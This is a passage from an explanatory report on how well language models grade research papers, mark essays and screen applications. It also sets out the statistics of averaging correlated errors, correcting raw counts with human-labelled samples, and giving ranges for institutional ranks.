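The "best setup" columns slightly overstate how well the models perform, since nobody could have known in advance which setup would do best. Even so, the correlations are all positive and mostly moderate. They are weakest in clinical medicine on both standards.

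Medium-sized models, with roughly 24 to 32 billion parameters, did about as well as the commercial ones. Within a family, smaller versions tended to do slightly worse. Gemma with 12 billion parameters worked in all six fields, Gemma with 4 billion was weak in public health and biological sciences, and Gemma with 1 billion was too small to be useful. Only the Gemma family had versions that small, so the minimum useful size could differ in other families. Models that reason at length before answering took five to ten times as long and had no clear advantage, perhaps because an abstract gives them too little to reason about.

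"As good as the large models" refers to the large models available at the time of the study. ChatGPT 4o came out in May 2024, and every model in the study is well below the best of December 2026. The study found that a university could have downloaded a free model and lost little compared with the commercial services of the time. We don't know whether a current top model would rank papers much better.

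Adding four example articles, one at each grade, improved the correlation with Thelwall's grades for six of ten models and with the department averages for nine of ten. This may be because the examples changed from run to run, not because they taught the models anything about grading. Changing the examples made the models' answers vary more, and averaging works better on varied answers.

Averaging five runs beat a single run in all 16 comparisons, but the size of the benefit depends on the model. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (Thelwall, 2025), a larger study covering every field of the REF, ran Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters five times on each of 104,187 articles. Gemma gave the same score all five times for 95.7% of them, so averaging raised the correlation by at most 2%. Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for only 45% of articles, and averaging raised its correlation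 by 8%.

In that larger study, Gemma's scores correlated positively with the department averages in all 34 fields, but the correlation was below 0.3 in most of them. The average correlation was 0.239, compared with 0.252 for ChatGPT 4o-mini and 0.285 for ChatGPT 4o. The larger model did have an advantage here, and the sample was far bigger than in the comparison of thirteen models.

### What a moderate correlation can support

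If the model's scores and the expert's grades both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.43 means that the model will rank two randomly chosen papers in the same order as the expert about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That could be useful over thousands of papers, but no author should lose a job or a promotion because of the model's scores.

Thelwall and Mohammadi recommend using the scores for ranking, for example to show that an article is in the top 5% of a set. In a set of 500 articles, with the same correlation and bell curves, only about five of the model's top 25 would also be in the expert's top 25. Random selection would find about one. The model is therefore much better than chance at identifying the best work, but most of the articles it picks are still wrong.

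Some of the disagreement comes from the expert scores, because experts often disagree about the same paper. There is no large collection of published articles across many fields with several expert grades for each, so we can't say how close 0.43 is to the level of agreement between two professors. The REF could have supplied that evidence, since two experts scored each output separately before discussing their scores.

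Universities and funders could defend some uses more easily than others. A manager using a model to help choose which of 300 papers to reread can tolerate many errors, because a person corrects them. Comparing the averages of large departments is also safer than comparing individuals, as long as the errors are mostly random and so tend to cancel out. A model's verdict on a single paper is harder to defend, because no person corrects it and its error isn't averaged with others.

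### Why the grades themselves are unreliable

Models also use very little of the scale, a problem that doesn't show up in ranks. In the comparison of thirteen models, none gave a 1*. In the larger study, the average score over all fields was 2.66 for Gemma, 3.15 for ChatGPT 4o-mini and 3.22 for ChatGPT 4o, compared with 3.10 for the REF experts. A university that switched from 4o-mini to Gemma would see its average fall by about half a star without any change in its research.

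The effect varies by field. Gemma scored 8,939 business and management articles and gave none of them more than 3*. The same happened in education, sociology, history, philosophy and several other subjects. Fletcher and colleagues note that REF funding goes only to work graded 3* or 4*, so a funder that took such scores literally would move a lot of money between subjects. Thelwall and Mohammadi treat the scores as useful only for ranking articles within a field.

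Fletcher and colleagues tried to find the cut-offs that would turn a model's scores into grades. They gave ChatGPT 4.1, an older commercial model, the full texts of 822 business papers that 11 institutions had submitted to REF 2021. It scored each paper out of 100 five times. The researchers then worked backwards from each institution's published percentages to find where the grade boundaries would have to lie. By this method, a paper needed about 49 points for a 2*, 59 for a 3* and 69 for a 4*.

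When boundaries are chosen this way, a match with the published totals shows little about individual papers. A teacher who knows that 30% of a class should get an A can always find a cutoff that gives 30% an A, even if the exam measured only handwriting. The match would be more convincing if boundaries fitted to some institutions then predicted the results of others.

The scores also varied enough between runs to warrant caution. For 48% of the papers, the highest and lowest of the five scores were more than five points apart, and the 3* band is only about ten points wide. Averaging the five scores reduces this variation, but a paper near a boundary could still change grade if someone ran the test again. Fletcher and colleagues propose sending these borderline papers to human reviewers. That is a sensible way to handle random variation, but it would miss a paper that the model scores wrongly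 and far from any boundary.

### A guess based on the abstract

Unlike the other studies, *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) used actual reviewers' ratings of individual papers. The information school at the University of Sheffield reviews its own staff's work to decide what to submit to the REF. With the authors' permission, the researchers obtained the ratings and review summaries for 58 articles. ChatGPT 4o, ChatGPT 4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash each scored the articles 30 times in each format, and the averages had a moderate positive correlation with the school's ratings. With only 58 articles from one school, the study could not show which model was best.

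When Gemini received the complete PDFs, 95% of its 1,740 answers were a 3, so a single answer gave almost no information about the article.

Giving the models the whole paper did not clearly improve their scores over giving them only the title and abstract. A human reviewer who scored papers just as well without opening them would not be checking their methods, and Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models are guessing quality, not evaluating it. These guesses can still be informative, because careful researchers may also write better abstracts. But they will probably fail when reading the paper matters most, such as when it looks sound but has a fatal error that the abstract doesn't reveal.

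The models also wrote reports with their scores, but these explain the scores poorly. Working from an abstract, ChatGPT criticised one study for giving too little detail about its sample size, participants and data coding, all of which the full article described. Another time it gave the top score but still listed improvements. The human reviewers were more specific. They wrote that one study's results could be useful where it was done but were unlikely to matter elsewhere, while Gemini wrote that it demonstrated "international excellence". Langfeldt and colleagues suspect that models struggle to give low scores because every paper presents its topic as important, and the models have little else to judge by.

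An author who asked a university to explain a low score could receive several fluent paragraphs unrelated to how the score was produced. The explanation might also contain a factual error about the paper, which the author could then dispute.

### What universities already do

The REF's organisers have not handed any grading to models. The overview in the final guidance of November 2026 describes the exercise as expert review and does not mention AI. Earlier, in *Use of generative AI in application preparation and assessment*, an announcement from the national research funder UKRI, REF director Rebecca Fairbairn promised a policy on generative AI that would be developed with the panels. Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) quotes Catriona Firth of Research England, one of the funding bodies that run the REF, on the round after 2029. She said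 the organisers would not adopt anything radically different without testing it first, because so much money is at stake.

Universities have adopted generative AI faster than they have set policies for it. The REF-AI project, led by Richard Watermeyer of the University of Bristol, found it in wide use for preparing REF submissions, though how much and how it was used varied greatly between institutions. A response in *Generative AI and the REF*, published by the Higher Education Policy Institute, says that most of this happens "quietly in the background". Academics can't question a model's score for their papers if they don't know it exists. The REF-AI report recommends that every university publish a policy, according to Research Information's *Scepticism over increased use of AI in research assessment*.

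Some universities have written rules on using AI. The London School of Economics's *Use of AI in REF preparations* allows staff to use AI to identify eligible outputs, collate data and draft case studies, provided that people verify and edit the result. Its list of suitable tasks does not include scoring papers.

The project also surveyed almost 400 academics and professional staff. Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* reports that two-thirds strongly disagreed with universities using AI to support their internal assessment of outputs, and three-quarters strongly disagreed with REF panels using AI to assess outputs. Only 23% supported the most popular use, help with developing impact case studies. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the opposition was consistent across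 every use in the survey.

Many of the people involved nevertheless expect more automation. In HEPI's *Pause for REFlection*, members of the project describe a broad consensus that AI will inevitably play a larger part in the REF, perhaps to the point of full automation. Staff who expect this may still think it is a bad idea.

### Crediting the right work and the right person

Two of these studies found by accident that a model can give a researcher a score that isn't for their paper. In early trials with ChatGPT's public chat page, Fletcher and colleagues noticed that the paper sometimes did not reach the model, which then invented a paper and gave it a plausible score. They began asking for comments on each criterion, partly to confirm that the model had received the real text. In the comparison of thirteen models, Llama 4 Scout sometimes scored the four example articles as well as the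 one it was supposed to judge. Software that copied the first number from such a reply would give the author another article's score.

Both errors are easy to catch in a small experiment, where somebody reads the replies, but nobody reads them in a run of 100,000 articles. A simple safeguard is to make the model repeat the title with each score and have ordinary software compare that title with the record.

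Asking a model to name the leading people in a field is riskier, because it has to recall them from its training data. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025) asked six open-weight models with between 8 and roughly 70 billion parameters to recommend physicists, and checked the names against publication records. The models mostly named real scientists, but were less accurate when the request specified a field, a period or a career stage. They consistently favoured senior scholars, even though some requests were for people early in their careers. They also named too many White scientists and too few Asian ones compared with the records. Their answers were unstable, and those from the larger Llama 3.1 70B varied the most.

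A conference organiser or a funder looking for reviewers could easily use a list like that. People left out would never know. Being included would be another sign of prominence, which might make someone more likely to appear in the next list. Citation counts also tend to reward people who are already well known, but a model has the further problem that it can't show which papers led it to a name.

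Citation databases can also credit the wrong people. They assign millions of papers to authors and institutions automatically, and have to decide whether papers under the same name belong to one person. If the software merges two researchers, one profile gains work its owner didn't do, and if it splits one researcher into two profiles, each shows only part of that person's work. Thelwall (2026), in *Large language models and responsible research evaluation*, lists missing citations and wrongly classified articles among the errors that researchers should be able to check. A researcher can spot a missing paper in a citation profile and report it, but a model's assessment of the same researcher has no entry to correct.

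The REF partly avoids the question of personal credit. Its 2029 rules continue a move from judging individuals to judging institutions and groups, and the published list of outputs will not be organised by author. But a university has to rate its own staff's papers to choose which to submit, and it knows who wrote them. The Sheffield school does not use its ratings for promotion or appraisal. Another university could use its ratings that way, and a cheap model would let it score every paper its staff had ever written.

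### The case for using models anyway

Thelwall puts the cost of the 2021 REF at £471 million, of which the expert panels accounted for only £24 million. Replacing the national panels with a model would therefore save only around 5% of the total. Most of the rest fell on universities. Fletcher and colleagues cite an official estimate that internal review groups took up 34% of £430 million, or about £146 million. The larger savings are in these internal reviews, where staff oppose AI somewhat less strongly and the rules are less public.

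Running a model costs almost nothing by comparison. Suppose every output in REF 2021 had an abstract and was run through the model five times, with 1,500 tokens of input and a 1,000-token report each time. This would cost about $600 at the current prices of Claude Haiku 5.5, a budget model, and about $48,000 with Claude Fable 5.2, which is 80 times the price. Even the larger sum is trivial next to £2 billion a year, so price is a bad reason to choose a small model for a national assessment. Privacy and the ability to store the exact model are better reasons, as they are in hiring.

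Consistency is another argument for models. Fletcher and colleagues point out that human reviewers are inconsistently swayed by personal connections, the prestige of an institution or publisher, and lack of time. A model's biases at least apply to everyone in the same way. This helps if somebody measures the biases and corrects for them. Otherwise, a consistent bias is worse than an erratic one for the people it disadvantages, because it affects them every time.

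The strongest argument for ranking research with a model may be that the alternatives are weak. Many committees already judge papers by their journal or citation count. Citations mainly reflect scientific influence, are a poor guide to rigour or benefit to society, and tend to favour men over a whole career. A short, weak paper that raises an interesting question may collect many citations, while the paper that settles the question gets few. Thelwall's earlier research found that ChatGPT's scores agreed with expert judgment better than citation indicators did in most fields. A model's ranking could therefore be an improvement for a panel that would otherwise use citations.

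### Thelwall's principles for responsible use

Thelwall's rules build on the Leiden Manifesto, a widely cited 2015 set of ten principles for using citation data. He argues that all ten apply to language models and adds two more.

- Numbers should support expert judgment, not replace it.
- Evaluators should measure research against the mission of the institution or person.
- They should protect good research on local subjects.
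- The data and the method should be open and simple.
- The people judged should be able to verify both.
- Comparisons should allow for differences between fields.
- A judgment of an individual should rest on a qualitative reading of the person's whole body of work.
- Evaluators should avoid false precision.
- They should consider how the assessment will change researchers' behaviour.
- They should review their indicators regularly.
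- They should weigh the costs and benefits of each method (new).
- They should comply with copyright law (new).

To make scores verifiable, Thelwall asks evaluators to publish the prompt, the exact model and version, the settings and the random seed (a number that lets someone else reproduce the output). But reproducing a score proves only that the evaluator reported it correctly. Even a small model has billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from them why one paper got a 2 and another a 3. Thelwall accepts this and notes that models can produce plausible explanations even for poor decisions.

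Openness also makes the scores easier to game. An author who knows the prompt and the model can run drafts through it until the score goes up. Thelwall doubts that this would work well, since journal reviewers may reject inflated claims and evaluators can change models. The evidence on abstracts is more worrying, because ChatGPT gives higher scores to articles with longer abstracts, and authors can easily lengthen an abstract. Nobody yet knows whether longer abstracts go with better research or whether length itself raises the score.

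Copyright is a practical obstacle. Some publishers forbid processing their articles with AI tools, and the rules differ between countries. A British university can probably score abstracts for research purposes, while a commercial consultancy doing the same work might need permission. Small models that run locally have an advantage here, because running them does not train them on the articles or send the articles to another company.

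The cost-benefit principle could undermine the first one. Thelwall allows that some decisions may not be important enough to justify experts' time. An underfunded department with 250 applicants for a post could make that argument. He suggests that models might help with such a first sift if experts cross-check the results, but says it is unclear whether models can judge a researcher's overall contribution at all. The decision is important to the 249 people who don't get the post. If evaluators weigh only their own time and money, they will tend to use the weakest method on the people with the least power to object.

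Thelwall considers models "more of a threat" than a benefit at present for scoring single articles in appointments and promotions, because evaluators may take an individual score seriously when it is meaningful only as a rank within a larger set.

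## What happens to errors when many judgments are added up?

Thelwall advises reading a score only as part of a large set. This works only if errors on single papers mostly cancel out, which requires that they have little in common. Whether the scores are accurate enough also depends on how an organisation uses them, because a model that is good enough for averaging can still give a badly wrong count or rank two institutions in the wrong order.

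### Averaging several judgments

Suppose a model marks essays out of 100 and its errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of its marks fall within 10 points of the correct mark. A university averages five marks for each essay, from five models or five runs of one model. If the five errors are unrelated, high and low ones partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the error in the average is 10 divided by the square root of five, or about 4.5 points.

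Usually the errors are related, because whatever misleads one model about an essay tends to mislead the next. Let s be the standard deviation of one judgment's error and r the correlation between the errors of any two judgments. The mean of n judgments then has a variance (the standard deviation squared) of

s² × (r + (1 − r) / n)

Suppose each of n judgments has an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the summed errors contains s² once for each judgment and r × s² once for each of the n × (n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean error, r × s² + (1 − r) × s² / n. Extra judgments shrink only the part divided by n, so the variance never falls below r × s².

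| Number of judgments | Standard deviation if errors are unrelated | Standard deviation if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 7.7 |

With a correlation of 0.6, five judgments are worth about one and a half independent ones, and the first few provide almost all of the possible gain. The formula leaves out error that is the same on every essay, such as marking them all 4 points too low.

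### Thirty copies of the same mistake

Fermi problems ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. Their answers are numerical, so researchers can measure exactly how much averaging helps, although the problems don't involve judging people. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 529 of these problems to 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 11 of them below 15 billion, and collected 2.51 million answers. Teams of two to thirty copies of a model answered each problem separately, and the researchers averaged each team's answers on a scale that measures errors in powers of ten.

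For the median model, a team of thirty copies had an error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's, and the largest reduction was 5.4%. If the answers had scattered randomly around the right one, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

On a given question, one copy's deviation from the model's usual answer didn't predict another's. But about 91% of the variance in a model's errors came from the mistake it repeated every time it saw the same question. This makes r about 0.91 in the formula, so thirty copies are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones.

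Different models shared fewer mistakes. Their errors correlated at 0.59. At that correlation, thirty models would be worth 1.65 independent ones. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had a 6.6% smaller error than teams made from each of the five alone. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. An organisation that can find out which model is best should therefore use only that one.

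When copies of a model in teams of five were shown one another's answers and revised their own, disagreement within the teams fell by 93% after two rounds, but the error they shared hardly changed. A rejected applicant who hears that five copies of a model reached the same verdict therefore learns almost nothing about whether it is correct.

The models in this study answered without extended reasoning, and none of them was a leading model. The effect may also be larger or smaller for CVs or papers. Averaging helps more when a model's answers vary a lot from run to run, as with the model in Thelwall's tests that gained 8% from averaging five runs. In the Fermi study, averaging cut one model's error by 22% on a set of only 15 questions about counting objects in containers.

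### Three markers who agree with one another

Universities often have a second person mark an essay to catch the first marker's mistakes. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested whether a second or third model can catch another model's mistakes in the same way. They obtained 761 psychology assignments and their official marks from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. The models were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both leading models when the tests ran in March 2026, and Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter version of Google's model, so the problem they found is not confined to small models.

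The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose among 27 prompts for each model and the rest to test the results. They combined the three marks in four ways, including a plain mean, a median and a mean weighted towards the more accurate models. The weighted mean was not reliably better than the best single model at any of the universities.

All three models pulled their marks towards the low 60s. When human markers put two assignments 10 points apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 points apart on average. The combined mark was 11.6 points too high for work that had received less than 50, and 11.9 points too low for work that had received a First, the top class of British degree. A student with consistently excellent work would lose the most, and marking the work again with another model would not help.

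The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.90 and 0.93. At that level, the formula predicts that averaging three markers will cut the error by about 3%. The typical error at Manchester Metropolitan fell by very close to that amount, from 10.8 points for a single model to 10.5 for the weighted mean.

Part of this correlation comes from the human marks. Each assignment had only one official mark, and if that mark was wrong, all three models would appear to make the same mistake. After allowing for the human mark, Corsi and colleagues still found correlations of 0.74 to 0.78. Luck in the human marks also explains some of the squeezing, since a very high mark is more likely than an average one to include some good luck. But luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because Gemini's marks at Cambridge had less than half the spread of the human ones.

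Agreement between the models was a poor sign of accuracy. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models agreed with one another most and with the human markers least. The best model differed between universities, but the average came close to the best one at each, so a university with no data for choosing a model could use the average to avoid picking a poor one.

### Counting cases

Counting goes wrong in a different way, because false positives and missed cases rarely cancel out. Suppose 5% of 10,000 job applications contain a false claim about a qualification, and a model checks for such claims with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate.

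- Of the 500 applications with a false claim, the model flags 450 and misses 50.
- Of the 9,500 honest applications, it flags 950.
- It therefore flags 1,400 in total, and 950 of those are wrong.

An employer that reported the raw count would say that 14% of applicants lie, nearly three times the true share. Screening a million applications would not correct this error, because the model would still flag 14% of them.

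The raw count also distorts comparisons. If the true share was 5% one year and 10% the next, the model would flag 14% and then 18%, so the count would rise by less than a third even though dishonesty had doubled.

If the two error rates are known, the employer can work backwards. The flagged share is made up of the true cases that the model catches and the honest ones that it wrongly flags. Solving for the true share gives

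true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In this example, the corrected share is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is the true share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and shows that the raw share is too high when the property is rare and too low when it is common. With the error rates in this example, the raw share switches from too high to too low at a true share of 50%.

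The correction fixes the total but doesn't change any individual label. The employer now knows that about 500 applicants made a false claim, but it doesn't know which ones, and about two in three of the 1,400 people on its list are innocent. A government could reasonably use the corrected figure to decide whether false claims are a growing problem, but not to decide whether a particular applicant lied.

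### When the correction fails

The corrected total is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the employer believed that rate was 8% instead of 10%, the formula would give a true share of 7.3%. At 12% it would give 2.6%, and above 14% the result would be negative.

Researchers often estimate these rates from few cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments, based on a model's comparison of 65,704 pairs of comments. Checked against human labels, the model identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (its sensitivity) and wrongly marked 3 of 94 other pairs as similar, a false positive rate of 3.2%. One more or one fewer false positive would have changed that rate to 4.3% or 2.1%. The study properly accounted for this uncertainty by letting both error rates vary when it calculated its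 confidence intervals, but it also had to assume that the rates were the same for all 65,704 pairs.

No formula can estimate how many cases a model missed if the model flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model checked the conversations of automated agents that handle transactions for customers. In one batch it reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. When the flagged share is zero, the correction gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the model's sensitivity. An organisation must therefore also have people check some of the cases the model passes.

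### Ranking institutions

A ranking depends on the differences between averages, which are often much smaller than the errors in single scores. Suppose the papers of one university deserve an average grade of 3.05 and those of another 3.00, and a model grades each paper with an independent random error of standard deviation 0.5. With 100 papers from each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.07, larger than the true gap of 0.05, so the wrong university comes out ahead about 24% of the time.

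More papers solve this problem if the errors are random. But the model might also score the better university's papers 0.1 too low on average. This could happen if that university's staff write short abstracts, since ChatGPT gives higher scores to articles with longer ones. The better university's expected average score would then be 0.05 below the other's.

| Papers from each university | Wrong order, random error only | Wrong order, with a systematic error of 0.1 |
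|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 76% |
| 400 | 8% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99% |

More data now makes the mistake almost certain. It also makes the wrong ranking look more reliable, because anyone who repeats the ranking process with new papers and the same model will get the same order.

The averaging formula shows the same problem. If each university has its own systematic error, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors on any two of its papers have a correlation of only about 0.04. This correlation has little effect on the average of five papers. For an average of 1,000, it raises the standard deviation of the error from 0.016 to 0.10. A correlation too small to notice in a pilot study can therefore account for nearly all of the error in a national ranking.

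*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found this effect in simulations that ranked items from comparisons made by judges of differing reliability. With a standard method that treats all judges as equally reliable, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so less and less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals shrank while the bias stayed the same. Allowing for differences between the judges fixed this, although the simulated judges differed in exactly the way the improved method assumed.

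### Ranking restaurants from their reviews

*Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions* (Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on a complete ranking task. Five open-weight models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, read 474 reviews of four London restaurants by 132 people. Each model labelled each review ten times on a five-step scale from very negative (0) to very positive (4). The researchers averaged the labels and ranked the restaurants. They repeated this with three of the models on 600 reviews of twelve restaurants in Madrid.

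They then tested the rankings by redrawing the models' answers at random from the ten runs, to see whether the winner depended on luck in the runs. They also redrew the reviewers, to see whether the winner depended on who happened to write a review.

| Ranking of the London restaurants | Winner's lead (scale of 0 to 4) | Same winner with redrawn model runs | Same winner with redrawn reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
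| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.017 | 86% | 47% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.024 | 90% | 54% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.077 | 100% | 71% |
| Ornith 35B | 0.065 | 100% | 71% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.036 | 100% | 61% |
| Average of all five | 0.037 | 100% | 61% |

An organisation that tested its system only by rerunning it would conclude that the three largest models had found a clear winner. With a different set of reviewers, those models would often have picked another restaurant. The leads were tiny, and with 132 reviewers a difference had to reach roughly 0.25 to 0.42 before the researchers could call it real. Any of the four restaurants could therefore have been the best. In Madrid, five to eight of the twelve restaurants were still possible winners.

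The reviewers' own star ratings also failed to identify a single best restaurant, leaving two candidates in London and seven in Madrid, so the models did not cause the ambiguity. A clearer answer would have required more reviewers. More model runs would have added little, since one to five per review were enough to make the models' randomness small compared with the uncertainty about the reviewers.

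Averaging the five models made the winner very repeatable but did not widen its lead. The combined lead on any pair of restaurants is the mean of the five models' leads on that pair, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Gemma 4 E4B put The Ivy ahead of J. Sheekey and the other four did the reverse, which reduced the combined lead.

The researchers also found that when they rounded to the nearest label at every stage, the four London restaurants ended up with at most two different scores, and in most cases all four tied at "positive". To avoid this error, a system should simply keep the decimals until the end.

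Redrawing runs and reviewers cannot reveal a mistake that all the models share. If they all misread irony and one restaurant attracted ironic reviewers, every test in the table would still look fine. Finding such an error requires comparing the models' judgments with human ones.

### Checking a random sample by hand

An organisation can measure its model's errors by having people label a random sample of the cases. For example, it might investigate 400 of the 10,000 applications. Suppose the model flags 14% of the sample and the investigators find false claims in 5%. The model overcounts by 9 percentage points, so the organisation subtracts 9 points from the model's 14% for the remaining applications.

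This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which combines many model outputs with a few human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out the general formula:

estimate = w × (average model output on unlabelled cases) + average over labelled cases of (human label − w × model output)

The weight w sets how much the estimate relies on the model. When w is 1, the formula is the subtraction just described, and when w is 0, it uses only the human labels. The choice of a fixed weight affects only the estimate's precision. The estimate is still right on average, however biased the model is, because the formula uses the labelled sample to measure and remove the bias.

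It makes a large difference in this example. The table shows how precisely the organisation could estimate the true share, which is 5%, from 400 randomly chosen human labels.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±2.1 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction, with error rates from the 400 labels | ±3.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | ±3.1 |
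| Prediction-powered inference, best weight (0.32) | ±1.9 |

Two of the three methods that use the model do worse than ignoring its output. The model's 10% false positive rate adds too much noise when only 5% of cases have the property. With the best weight, the model helps only as much as about 130 extra human labels would. At Claude Haiku 5.5's prices, running the model on all 10,000 applications costs about $4. If each investigation takes 15 minutes, the 400 human labels take 100 hours, so human labor accounts for nearly all the expense of a trustworthy total.

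*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating in advance how many labels a study needs. If the model's outputs are uninformative, the study needs as many labels as it would without the model. A small pilot can therefore show whether the model is worth including.

Better methods can reduce the number of human labels needed. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimated the share of misinformation in a set of news headlines with three low-cost models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Its method chose headlines for human labelling as it went along and needed 616 labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best competing method. The intervals remain valid however often the auditor looks at the results, so the auditor can stop as soon as the answer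 is precise enough. This flexibility requires extra labels. An auditor who fixed the sample size beforehand and looked once would need only about 380 for an interval of that width, without using a model.

Design-based supervised learning uses a sample of human labels to correct for model errors in studies of what explains an outcome, such as whether applicants from one region make more false claims. The researcher sets each case's chance of getting a human label. If that chance is one in 25, each model error found in the sample counts 25 times in the correction, to represent errors in the unchecked cases. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) tested the method on 18 text classification tasks from the social sciences. The method's estimates had little bias, and their confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The method does not produce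 a reliable label for each document, and it depends on accurate human labels.

Rogan and Gladen's correction still has the advantage that the labelled sample need not have the same base rate as the cases of interest, as Lee and colleagues show. An employer could measure the two error rates this year and reuse them next year, even if the share of false claims had changed. That works only if the error rates themselves stay the same.

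### Measuring errors separately for each group

Comparisons between groups can be badly wrong even when the overall error rates are correct. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 applicants come from each of two countries, and 5% of each group made a false claim. The model catches 90% of false claims in both groups. It handles one country's qualifications well and wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants from there, but it wrongly flags 15% of those from the other country.

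| | Country A | Country B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of false claims | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Share flagged | 9.25% | 18.75% | 14% |
| Corrected with the overall rate of 10% | below 0 | 10.9% | 5% |
| Corrected with each country's own rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The overall total is correct, so checking it would reveal no error. But the correction makes one group look completely honest and the other more than twice as dishonest as it is, which exaggerates the difference between them more than the raw figures did.

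*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a judge model's errors reversed the ranking of two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. But Mistral Large, which decided which answers were correct, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points. Correcting both results with the same error rates increased Qwen's false lead to 33 points, and the confidence interval ruled out a tie.

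Using separate error rates for the two models removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval ran from a 64-point lead for Qwen to a 53-point lead for Gemma, too wide to show which was ahead. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead by about 10 points. No correction can fully make up for a judge this poor. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each item compared and weakening the claim if those rates are high or differ much.

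A drawback is that every group needs its own labelled sample. If 400 labels give acceptable precision for one group, ten groups need 4,000, and a small group may not have 400 members. Using error rates measured elsewhere is also risky. The models in Corsi and colleagues' study were off by an average of 8.3 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge, and differences in the mix of grades explained only about an eighth of that gap.

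### Giving a range for each rank

Publishing a range of possible ranks is cheaper than collecting more data, and it discourages readers from treating small differences as important. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software that calculates such ranges and illustrates it with the 2018 mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The United Kingdom came 13th of 37 countries. When the software compared it with every other country and adjusted for the number of comparisons, six countries were clearly better and 14 clearly worse, so the United Kingdom's true rank could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd. Twelve countries could have belonged in the top five.

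Some rankings contain almost no information. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) compared 61 Dutch hospitals by deaths within 30 days of surgery for abdominal aneurysms, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The confidence intervals for the hospitals' ranks covered the whole table, so the data could barely distinguish the hospitals from one another. The method can find differences when the data contain them, since only seven hospitals could have come first when the paper compared them by type of surgery instead.

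Putting institutions into broad tiers is a simpler alternative. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for German public administration, used the budget model GPT-4o mini as its judge and ran it ten times on the same 200 items per task. The uncertainty from the judge alone was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking, so *MÖVE* recommends reading the results as tiers. However, an institution just below a tier boundary may still lose as much as it would have from being one place lower in a ranking.

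All these ranges cover only random error. In the example of the two universities, with 1,000 papers each and a systematic error of 0.1, a standard 95% interval would show the worse university as significantly better about 61% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that systematic error, experts would have to regrade about 400 papers from each university, assuming they made no errors themselves.

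### Leaving close cases undecided

An organisation can also have the model leave close cases for a person to decide. Of these remedies, only this one can change an individual's result, but it requires the model to identify which cases are close.

Asking a model how confident it is works poorly as a way to decide which cases it should leave to people. Corsi and colleagues collected a confidence rating with every mark but dropped the ratings from their analysis because they were uninformative. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) compared several ways of predicting when a model's verdict would match people's. Fixed measures, such as stated confidence or the probability the model assigned to its answer, did not work reliably across models and datasets. A small program trained on human labels for the specific model and task did better. Abstaining well therefore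 requires people to provide those labels as well as judge the cases the model leaves to them.

Abstaining also changes the totals. If the model declines to judge difficult applications, a count of false claims in the rest covers only the easy cases. The employer has to add human reviewers' decisions on the difficult ones before calculating a share or a rank.

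## What happens when many employers use the same or similar models?

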